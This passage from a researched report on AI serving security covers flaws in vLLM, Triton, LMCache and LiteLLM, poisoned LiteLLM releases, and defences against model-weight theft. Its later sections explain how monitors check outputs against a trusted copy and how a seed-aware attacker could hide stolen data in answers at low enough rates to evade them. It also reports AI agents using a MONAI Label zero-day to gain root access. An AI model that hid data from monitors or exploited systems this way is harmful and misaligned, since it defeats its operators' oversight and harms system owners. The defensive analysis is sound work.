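Fixing it took several attempts. Version 0.11.1 switched the feature off by default, which left operators exposed if they needed the feature, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*. The developers later added a check on positions, but a caller could bypass it by sending several embeddings at once. When the server finished processing one, it could switch off the check while still processing another. NixOS's *vLLM* lists this bypass as fixed in version 0.26.0 and rates the remaining risk as disruption of service rather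 than loss of data.

### Malicious models

An attacker can also take over a server without sending it any requests, by getting the operator to load a malicious model. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python code, and vLLM has a setting that lets operators refuse to run it. In three cases this setting or another safety check failed.

| Flaw | Why the protection failed |
| --- | --- |
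| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM ran code supplied with the model without consulting the setting |
| CVE-2026-41523 | The safety check used a Python command, `assert`, that Python ignores in its optimised mode |
| CVE-2026-4944 | For two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, vLLM always allowed the code to run |

CVE-2026-22807 let an attacker's code run while the server was starting, before it could accept requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) states that the attack "does not require API access". vLLM 0.14.0 fixed it. CVE-2026-41523 affected only servers running in optimised mode, and NVD lists 0.22.0 as the fixed version. With CVE-2026-4944, vLLM ran the code even if the operator had explicitly refused it. None of these records mentions a real attack.

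The risk here depends on who can choose or change the model, so neither a login nor a rate limit on the API reduces it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises operators to load only trusted models and block the server's access to untrusted repositories. A company could do both by keeping approved copies in its own storage, although someone would have to check each new version before the team could use it.

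### When a login helps

To exploit the video and embedding flaws, an attacker has to send the server a request. Requiring a login can therefore limit possible attackers to those with a valid credential. On a company's internal server that might be 200 employees, but a public service may give an account to anyone who asks.

vLLM's own API key didn't provide even this protection against the video flaw. GitLab's advisory notes that an attacker could get round the key through the unprotected `/invocations` address. A separate proxy with its own login would have kept strangers out. It wouldn't have stopped a malicious customer or someone with a stolen key, so operators still needed the update.

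### Unsafe code copied between projects

Many serving programs use the ZeroMQ library to pass messages between processes or machines. In 2024, the security vendor Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted these messages without authentication and decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. Anyone who could connect to the message port could take over the process.

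Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the company then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM".

Meta and Modular replaced pickle with formats that hold only data. NVIDIA added a cryptographic code to each message so the receiver could reject messages from anyone without the shared secret. Replacing pickle seems safer, because an attacker who takes over one machine may find the secret there and use it to run code on the others. vLLM moved to a newer engine without the flaw. When Oligo published its findings in 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

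Oligo demonstrated takeovers of TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any takeovers by attackers. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly on working inference servers. The number of open ports doesn't show how many servers are vulnerable, because many programs other than inference servers use ZeroMQ, and an open port doesn't show whether the program behind it uses pickle.

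The same mistake appeared in October 2026 in LMCache, which stores and shares the key-value cache for servers such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that a single message could make an LMCache server run the sender's code, and that no fixed version existed on 7 October. By default the server accepts connections only from its own machine, but the project's Kubernetes example opens it to every network the machine belongs to. The official containers run LMCache as root, the account with full privileges.

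These messages don't pass through the model's API, so requiring a login for it doesn't protect them. A firewall can block access to the internal ports, unless the attacker already controls a machine whose traffic the firewall allows.

### NVIDIA Triton

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server also exposed sensitive information in an error message. Triton can exchange large inputs and outputs with a program through shared memory, which both can read and write. It also uses a private shared memory area for its own internal messages. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an oversized request could produce an error containing the private area's name. Triton didn't check whether an area belonged to the caller, so an outsider could use the name to read and change the server's internal data through ordinary API functions.

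Wiz concluded that this could let an attacker take complete control without logging in, but withheld the details of the final stage. It reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix 81 days later. Wiz reported no attacks.

Triton and vLLM both returned detailed internal errors to people who didn't need them. A proxy that replaced these errors with a short message and a reference number would have hidden both secrets, and the operator could still have looked up the details in a private log. But honest developers would find it harder to work out why their requests had failed.

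### Attacks on real servers

The best-known flaws are not the ones with documented attacks.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Documented attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, video | To send a request | None confirmed |
| vLLM, embeddings | To send a request, with the feature on | None reported |
| vLLM, malicious models | The operator to load the model | None reported |
| ShadowMQ | A connection to an internal port | Demonstrations by Oligo |
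| Triton | To send requests | None reported |
| LMCache | A connection to an internal port | None reported |
| SGLang at NEAR AI | Not established | Yes |

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited these flaws. JFrog, which disclosed the LMCache flaw, gave operators no way to tell whether someone had attacked their server.

An attacker broke into NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang and stole data from 18 agents and about 100 users, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). This is the clearest case of an attacker using serving software to reach other people's data.

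Attackers have exploited related AI software too. In November 2026, CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI agents used the flaw to gain root access before a fix was available. *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes CISA's September additions, which included a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that vLLM's API relies on. The Starlette listing doesn't show that anyone used the flaw against vLLM.

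Operators may have very little time to update. On 21 April 2026 GitHub published an advisory about a server-side request forgery flaw in LMDeploy, a smaller serving program. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attempt to exploit it on a decoy server 12 hours and 31 minutes later, although no ready-made attack code was public. Sysdig thinks an AI model could produce an attack from an advisory that detailed. Request forgery is much easier to exploit than a memory error, so the 12-hour figure may not apply to flaws like the vLLM video one. The speed of this attempt is still a good reason not to wait for a monthly update.

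### What the serving process can reach

An attacker who runs code as the serving process can reach several things without breaking any further protection.

The server process has to load the model's weights to answer requests, so an attacker who controls it can read them from memory or from the files they came from. The attacker would still have to find a way to copy files this large to another machine.

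An attacker who takes over the server can read prompts and answers, because the server needs them in readable form. The number exposed depends on how busy the server is and how long the attacker stays. A server handling 10 requests a second processes 36,000 an hour. If several companies share the server, the attacker can read all of their traffic. vLLM's documentation warns that the program doesn't isolate customers who share a server process, and recommends a separate copy for each customer who needs isolation. Text from recent requests may also remain in memory, as in the Ollama leak.

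An attacker who takes over the server can read its environment variables, including any API keys. When vLLM uses Ray to spread a model over several machines, it copies nearly all of the main machine's environment variables to the others, so a cloud key meant only for the main machine can end up on every machine. Operators can list variables that vLLM shouldn't copy, but they first have to know that it copies them.

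The attacker can get temporary credentials for the server's cloud role from the cloud's metadata service, which was the first target in the LMDeploy case. Sysdig warns that GPU machines often have broad roles, which may cover stored models, training data and sometimes other cloud accounts. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have also stolen credentials through a request forgery flaw in MLflow, a program for managing models.

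A compromised server may be able to connect to databases, internal control pages and the other machines that run the same model. Ray's security model assumes that anyone who can connect to a cluster can run code on every machine in it, so dividing the network helps most between clusters. If a company splits 100 machines into 20 Ray clusters of five, with no routes between them, an attacker with access to one cluster can take over five machines instead of all 100.

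AWS offers a stricter version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, which gives credentials only to a caller that has first obtained a session token with a different type of request. Sysdig considers it the most worthwhile defence against request forgery, because a server tricked into fetching a URL as an image can't make that other request. IMDSv2 doesn't stop an attacker who can run code on the server, since they can make both requests. Sysdig also recommends a setting that stops containers on the default network from reaching the service, which can help even against that attacker. The safest choice is to give the server no role, or one that can only read the files it needs.

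### Changing the answers

Someone who controls the server can also change what customers receive. The simplest way is to edit an answer after the model has written it, for example by replacing the bank details in a reply about an invoice or adding a malicious package to a programming assistant's code. An attacker could also add hidden instructions to every prompt, or replace the weights so that the model behaves differently on chosen subjects.

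An attacker who takes over the server can also damage machines they have never accessed. As with an altered Ollama model, they can send harmful tool calls to a customer's agent, which will carry them out unless the customer has restricted the agent's tools or requires a person to approve each action.

Selective changes would be hard to notice, because models often give different answers to the same question and the altered answer arrives from the usual address over an encrypted connection. Chauvin and colleagues proposed a monitoring method that tracks log-probabilities and could detect a change to the weights. It would probably miss an attacker who edits one answer in 10,000, or who recognises the test prompts and answers them normally. The server's logs are no longer reliable either, because the attacker may be able to rewrite them.

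A customer can limit the harm by checking important details against a source other than the model. For example, a payment program could take bank details from its own database and use the model only to write the message around them.

### The same flaw on two servers

Suppose a company runs the same vulnerable video model on two servers, each handling 10 requests a second. Server A can connect to any address, and its cloud role lets it read all the company's storage and start new machines. Server B has no cloud role, loads its model from a local disk, and can connect only to a logging service and the site that hosts the company's videos. Each server's environment contains an API key for another service.

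Server B's list of allowed destinations might prevent it from fetching the attacker's video, but the table covers the case where the attack succeeds on both servers.

| What is at risk | Server A: broad role, open outbound traffic | Server B: no role, two allowed destinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Attacker can read them and send them anywhere | Attacker can read them but has difficulty moving them |
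| Prompts and answers | 36,000 an hour, copied as they arrive | Attacker can read them but has few ways to send them out |
| API key in the environment | Lost | Lost |
| Company's cloud storage | Everything the role can read | Nothing |
| New machines at the company's expense | As many as the account allows | None |
| Other systems | Any that accept its connections | The logging service and video site |
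| Answers to customers | Attacker can change them | Attacker can change them |

A and B differ most in the risk to cloud storage. On A, an attacker who takes over a single server could gain access to all the company's stored files with one request to the metadata service. On B, most of the remaining harm falls on the people using that server, because the inference process has to handle their prompts and answers.

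A rate limit does little to contain a server takeover. The takeover needs few requests, and afterwards the attacker can bypass the model's API and use the server role's credentials from their own computer, where the server's limits don't apply. The attacker also controls any limit that the serving software itself enforces.

On server B, a limit on a separate proxy can still slow the theft of text. The attacker can't open a connection to their own machine, so they may have to hide stolen text in the server's answers to their own requests. If the proxy allows each account 60 answers a minute of up to 8,000 characters, the attacker can take 480,000 characters a minute through one account. The server handles 3.6 million characters a minute if each request and its answer total 6,000 characters, so the attacker can take about 13% of the text. With eight accounts, they could take all of it. The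 API key fits in a single answer, so no practical limit would protect it.

The owner of server B can recover by building a new server from a clean copy, installing the fixed version and replacing the API key. The owner of server A also has to revoke the role's credentials and find out everything the attacker did with them. That includes looking for machines and accounts the attacker created, which could let them back in after the original server is gone.

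## LiteLLM and the theft of many keys from one gateway

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. Because it holds a working key for each of an organisation's model providers, one break-in can expose all of those keys. In 2026 attackers twice got credential-stealing code into LiteLLM's published releases, and attackers also broke into running gateways through flaws in the software.

### What a gateway does

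Model providers use different request formats, and each issues its own keys and bills. With LiteLLM, a program can call more than 100 models in the format that OpenAI uses. A typical setup works like this:

1. An administrator stores a key for each provider in the gateway and creates a "virtual key" for each team, with a budget.
2. A team's program sends its request to the gateway with the virtual key.
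3. The gateway checks the key and the remaining budget, translates the request, and forwards it with the provider's real key.
4. It records the cost against the team's budget and returns the answer.

The virtual key works only at the gateway, and the administrator can revoke it without disturbing other teams. The company also gets a single record of who used which model and what it cost. If one provider fails, the gateway can send the request to another.

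### The poisoned packages of March

LiteLLM is available on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection of packages where Python developers get most shared code. Many programs use LiteLLM as a component for calling models, without running a gateway.

A criminal group called TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* and LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe what happened:

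1. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy.
2. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages new versions, downloaded the latest Trivy each time it ran, so it installed the malicious one.
3. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which contained long-lasting credentials for publishing releases. The malicious scanner copied them.
4. On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used those credentials to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.

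LiteLLM could have prevented this by pinning the version of Trivy, running the scanner in a separate environment, or using publishing credentials that expire. It started work on all three within days.

The poisoned packages searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for remote servers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Datadog Security Labs also lists command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from build pipelines. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that LiteLLM does not own.

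LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI's figure is more believable. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, but 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute. Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 a minute, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations automatically take the newest version.

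### How many organisations lost something

In August the cybersecurity company CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines "potentially impacted" by the March attack. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) names Nvidia, AWS, Samsung and Salesforce among those potentially affected. It also reports CloudSEK's caveat that the figures are a reconstruction of exposure and need independent verification.

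The figure of 434,000 pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads, so it probably includes many pipelines that could have installed the package but didn't. Some pipelines may have received the package from a company's internal copy, which PyPI would not count, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The 119,000 downloads are good evidence that the package spread widely, but they don't show how many organisations lost credentials. To steal anything, the malware had to run, find something worth taking and get it past any limits on outgoing traffic. One pipeline may also download the same package dozens of times a day.

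Gateways were less exposed in March than the publicity suggested. LiteLLM's official container image uses fixed versions of its components, so companies running it did not receive the malware. The main risk was to developers' machines, build pipelines and gateways installed directly from PyPI. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because another package had installed it.

### The second compromise, in October

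On 21 October attackers published another poisoned version, 1.107.0, and this time the attack also affected the official container images. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

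More than four months later, on 10 October, an attacker used it. The agent system needed only enough access to propose code changes, but it held a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. This credential let the attacker alter any of the company's repositories, which they used to steal two engineers' credentials. In the other internal systems they reached, they looked mainly for model providers' API keys.

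Publishing a release normally required approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen credential to start the release and another to approve it. Because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the package, checking the signature would not have revealed the problem.

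The October malware was also better suited to attacking gateways. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how it read the provider keys from the gateway's database and, on cloud machines, requested the credentials of the server's role. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The poisoned container images stayed up for almost an hour longer, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

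The evidence of theft is stronger in this case. Wiz found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which models they gave access to (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). This is the usual first step towards reselling access. Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, but no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, so the number of victims is unknown.

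### Flaws in running gateways

An attacker can also break into a gateway that has only clean software. LiteLLM disclosed several serious flaws in 2026.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What it gave them | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid gateway key | The ability to run commands on the gateway | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710 | A connection to a gateway with certain settings | Management functions without a key | 1.84.0 |
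| CVE-2026-42208 | A connection to the gateway | A way to send commands to its database | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35030 | A gateway with an optional login method switched on | Access without a valid login | 1.83.0 |

CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 8 June. The flaw was in LiteLLM's function for testing connections to Model Context Protocol servers. The connection settings include a command that starts the server, and LiteLLM ran whatever command the caller supplied. The fix restricted the function to administrators.

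The test function requires a valid key, but a company with twenty teams may have given keys to hundreds of people and programs. Attackers also found a way to bypass the key check through CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the web framework that both LiteLLM and vLLM use. By altering a request's Host header, which names the intended server, a caller could use the test function without a key.

The security vendor Brandefense reports in *AI Gateway Exploitation* (2026) that attackers who combined the two flaws copied provider keys and database passwords from the gateway's environment variables. They also copied the tables of virtual keys, installed cryptocurrency miners and added their own login keys so that they could return. Brandefense warns that any gateway an attacker can connect to is vulnerable, but LiteLLM says the bypass worked only under three conditions. One was that the gateway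 accepted requests with any server name, so a reverse proxy that rejects unknown names would have blocked the bypass.

LiteLLM fixed the command flaw in 1.83.7 and the bypass in 1.84.0, but Brandefense lists 1.83.7 as the fixed version for both. An operator who stopped at 1.83.7 could still have left management functions open to strangers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* recommends installing 1.84.0 or later, which is safer.

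CVE-2026-42208 was a database flaw in the code that checks keys. The gateway has to run that code on any key a caller submits, so an attacker probably didn't need a valid one. The flaw was serious because the database can contain the provider keys.

Installing every new version immediately raises the risk of getting a poisoned one, but waiting leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. PyPI suggests delaying routine updates by a few days and installing security fixes immediately. A three-day delay would have avoided both poisoned LiteLLM releases, since PyPI and LiteLLM withdrew them within hours. LiteLLM now also gives some organisations the most serious fixes privately before publishing them, because attackers can work out a flaw from its fix, though this means everyone else waits longer for those fixes.

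### The gateway that mined cryptocurrency

On 12 June 2026 Darktrace, a British cybersecurity company, detected cryptocurrency mining on an AWS server named "LiteLLM-Proxy". SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes the server as a gateway with permission to use Amazon Bedrock. According to ThreatCluster's *Cryptomining Attack Exploits AI Gateway Vulnerabilities in AWS* (2026), the attacker got in by guessing passwords for the server's remote login service, which was open to the internet. If so, the attacker did not need a flaw in LiteLLM, and a firewall rule would have prevented the break-in.

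The mining used the server's processor and not Bedrock. Cloud customers usually pay the same hourly price for a busy server as for an idle one, so the mining may have added little to the bill. Access to Bedrock was worth much more, but the attacker may not have noticed it.

The server had its Bedrock access through a cloud role, so the attacker could use that access too. A gateway that only forwards prompts to Bedrock needs permission only to run a few models, but a shared gateway tends to accumulate permissions. If one team wants its prompts saved to cloud storage and another wants the gateway to search a customer database, an administrator may add both permissions to the same role. An attacker on the server can then reach the storage and customer data as well as the models, and replacing the provider keys doesn't remove that access.

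Vijayan writes in *AI gateways offer attackers the keys to the kingdom* that the attacker could have used the connected models and data, tampered with AI workflows or moved deeper into the company's cloud. These possibilities follow from the server's position, but Darktrace reported no abuse other than the mining.

### Five providers and twenty teams

Suppose a company uses models from five providers and has twenty teams. Its gateway holds one key for each provider and allows each team to spend $100 a day, so together the teams can spend at most $2,000 a day. Each provider's rate limits would allow $20,000 a day. These figures are invented.

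A thief with one team's virtual key has to go through the gateway, which refuses requests once the team has spent its $100. Someone who takes over the gateway itself can copy the five provider keys and call the providers directly. Those calls bypass the team budgets and are subject only to limits the providers enforce.

| What the attacker has | Limit that still applies | Most they can spend in a day |
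| --- | --- | --- |
| One team's virtual key | The team's budget at the gateway | $100 |
| The gateway, with no caps at the providers | The providers' rate limits | $100,000 |
| The gateway, with a $600 daily cap at each provider | The providers' caps | $3,000 |
| One of four smaller gateways, with its own provider keys capped at $150 each | The providers' caps | $750 |

Without caps at the providers, seizing the gateway is worth a thousand times as much as seizing one team's key. Caps cut that loss by 97%. Splitting the teams among four gateways cuts the remaining loss to a quarter, unless an attacker can use the same flaw on all four, which is likely if they all run the same vulnerable version.

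The $100 in the first row also depends on the gateway's software. Before the fix for CVE-2026-42271, a thief with a single team key could run commands on the gateway and copy the provider keys, which is the case in the second row. Even without a flaw, an update can change what a budget covers. In version 1.94.0, a person's own budget also limited what they spent with a team's key. LiteLLM's *v1.95.0* release notes list the removal of that rule as a breaking change. Anyone relying on a $10 personal limit inside a $100 team budget lost that limit when they updated.

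Provider caps have to leave room for the gateway to switch providers. If the teams spend their full $2,000 evenly across the five providers, each receives $400. If one provider fails and the gateway splits its share among the other four, each receives $500, which fits under a $600 cap. If the gateway sends all of it to one backup, that provider's total would be $800, and the cap would stop the service. A thief who uses up all five caps would also cut off all twenty teams until the next day.

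### Whether the concentration is worth it

Unit 42 recommends combining a gateway with a system that verifies the identity of each machine using it, so that a company can trace all its model traffic and spot unusual use. Unit 42's parent company sells a gateway and promotes it partly as a way to keep provider keys off developers' machines and build systems. The parent company has a commercial interest in that advice, but poisoned packages do steal keys from those places. If the gateway accepts connections only from the customer's network, a virtual key is also useless to a thief outside that network.

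Without a gateway, the company in the example might give each team its own key for each provider, or 100 keys in all. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, and a thief has one day to use it. With no caps, each leak can cost $20,000, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. With the gateway, leaks of the twenty team keys add only $20 a year to the expected loss, but an attacker might also seize the gateway, which would cost $100,000. The gateway has the lower expected loss unless the chance of that is above about 20% a year. That figure seems much too high for a well-run gateway on a private network, but after the attacks of 2026 it may not be too high for one that is open to the internet and seldom updated.

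Now suppose the providers cap spending. If each of the 100 separate keys has a daily cap of $30, the expected loss from leaks is $30 a year. For the gateway, with $600 caps and a 2% chance of seizure, the expected loss is about $80 a year. The gateway is now slightly worse, but both sums are trivial. Caps at the providers affect the bill far more than the choice between one gateway and 100 keys. However, somebody would have to manage 100 caps across five companies' websites, and some providers may not offer a cap for each key. Five provider caps with team budgets at the gateway are much easier to maintain, and they cover both kinds of theft.

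Caps don't protect the text that passes through the gateway. An attacker who takes over the gateway can read every team's prompts and answers for all five providers, while one leaked provider key usually exposes much less. The central logs need protection for the same reason. In March LiteLLM found that one logging feature could save callers' credentials in readable form, where administrators and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see them. A company might reasonably give a team with especially sensitive work its own gateway, or turn off logging for that team's prompts.

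Recovering from a seized gateway also takes more work than revoking and replacing one leaked virtual key. The company has to replace five provider keys, twenty virtual keys, the master key, the database password and any cloud credentials the server could obtain. It needs a written list of these in advance, because one forgotten key can let an attacker back in, as LiteLLM's own master key did in October.

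## Keeping weights on the server by limiting outbound traffic

An attacker who takes over an inference server can read the model's weights, but still has to move a very large file to another machine. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which gives its staff more time to notice a theft.

Once the thief has a complete copy, the company can't monitor how they use the model or enforce its safeguards.

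### What Anthropic announced

The limits were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic adopted the protections when it released Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. It had not established that the model needed the protections.

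Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, and singled out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more unusual. These limit the rate of outbound traffic from the secure environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusually heavy use suggests a theft. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make copying the weights unnoticed very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

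The ASL-3 security standard covers only some attackers, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out.

| Type of attacker | Covered | Not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private groups | Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources and new attack methods |
| Governments | Broad campaigns that use known methods | Campaigns aimed specifically at Anthropic |
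| Insiders | Staff with no access to systems that process weights | Staff who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

Anthropic changed the rule on insiders on 14 May, eight days before it activated the standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's list of policy changes (2026). The revised standard excludes the employees best placed to copy the weights, although Anthropic still restricts their access. To access the weights, they must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

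### Why a slow connection helps

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model sends. If an average answer takes up 2 kilobytes, a 1-terabyte weight file is as large as 500 million answers. A limit on outbound traffic can therefore delay the theft of the weights for days without customers ever noticing it.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

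| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied in the first 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | All |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | All |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 11% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 1% |

An incomplete copy of the weights is much less useful than its size suggests, because a model with most of its layers missing won't work. The owner can therefore prevent most of the harm by stopping the transfer before the copy is nearly complete.

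The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving the environment. If an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each may send 10 megabits a second, the servers together can send the whole weights file in 80 seconds.

### The traffic a service has to allow

A service that sends 100 gigabytes of answers a day averages 9.3 megabits a second. It couldn't operate under a limit much lower than the 10 megabits a second in the table, and would probably need a higher one for busy hours.

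An attacker who controls the server could in principle hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to users and have accomplices collect them through ordinary accounts. If the server normally sends 100 gigabytes of answers a day, the attacker could extract 1 terabyte in ten days without increasing traffic. This is the fastest possible case because it assumes that every bit of that traffic carries stolen data.

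An attacker could hide data in ordinary-looking messages, a technique called steganography. A filter can catch crude attempts, such as long strings of numbers, but a capable attacker could produce text that reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore proposes checking whether the model would have written the answer.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

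A model usually picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a formula that starts with a number called the seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed will nearly always produce the same tokens. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of them. The proposed system works like this:

1. A separate API server records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample and runs it through a trusted copy of the model.
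3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce that token with that seed.
4. The security team investigates when too many tokens are hard to explain.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted copy can process a finished answer in one pass. The sample can also be small. A service that sends 100 gigabytes a day in 2-kilobyte answers sends 50 million answers. If 1% carry stolen data, checking 0.2% of all answers should find about 1,000 of them.

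The check can't be exact because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which slightly changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of tokens were uncertain in this way.

A thief could still use that 2% to send out weights. A choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit, and about two in every 100 tokens offer such a choice, so 100 tokens could carry about two bits. With no checks, the thief could choose every token freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the same 100 tokens could carry about 1,660 bits.

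The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry stolen data, making the theft at least 200 times slower. In the example of 100 gigabytes a day, a theft that would have taken ten days would take about five and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The limit is calculated rather than measured in a real theft.

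The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, but its introduction gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The rate applies to each token, so a legitimate 500-token answer would cause five false alarms on average at 1%, while about one such answer in 20 would cause a false alarm at 0.01%. Either way, a company couldn't investigate every flagged token. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

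### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, proposed a monitor that compares a model's answers with those of a trusted copy. They found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed from the trusted copy's. The monitor therefore also considers how close the choice between tokens was, since rounding rarely explains a difference when one token scored well above the others.

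The monitor works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the server is compromised, at odds that are fair if the server is honest. Suppose 10% of an honest server's answers look suspicious, and each suspicious answer multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8 while each ordinary one multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average.

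The monitor raises an alarm when a $1 stake grows to $200. At fair odds, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 200, however long the betting continues. Possible error in the measured honest rate adds at most another 0.5%, so the risk of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 1%. If half of a compromised server's answers look suspicious, the stake reaches $200 after about 14 answers.

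This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and serving software stay similar to those used to measure the honest rate. A real service changes all three, so its operator would have to remeasure the rate fairly often.

In simulations on four models, the monitor caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The earlier token classifier, when set to raise an alarm on the first "dangerous" token, flagged nearly every honest run. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended that rule, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.

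An attacker who knows the seed can tell where honest differences are likely and is much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every attack that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. A longer run might have caught some.

At four characters per token, 100 gigabytes of answers a day is 25 billion tokens. At a leak of 0.03 bits per token, an attacker would need about 29 years to extract 1 terabyte of weights, but only about 21 answers of 500 tokens each to extract a 40-character API key. Output checks can therefore protect the weights much better than they protect small secrets on the same server.

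### What Anthropic has done since

In an October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Its main purpose is to detect attackers who alter a model after training, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). A similar comparison could reveal hidden data. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers on detecting theft. While building the prototype, the company also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, and the signing has exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

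Anthropic has also tested what its work would be like on isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that these were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolation would leave fewer routes out, but such a system still has to send answers to customers, and that route would still need to be checked.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though the specific measures may change. It expects to keep its weights well protected against most attackers but doesn't guarantee it.

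### RAND's security levels

A 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gave companies a common scale for protecting model weights. It defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a system could probably stop. The report also identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report.

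| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
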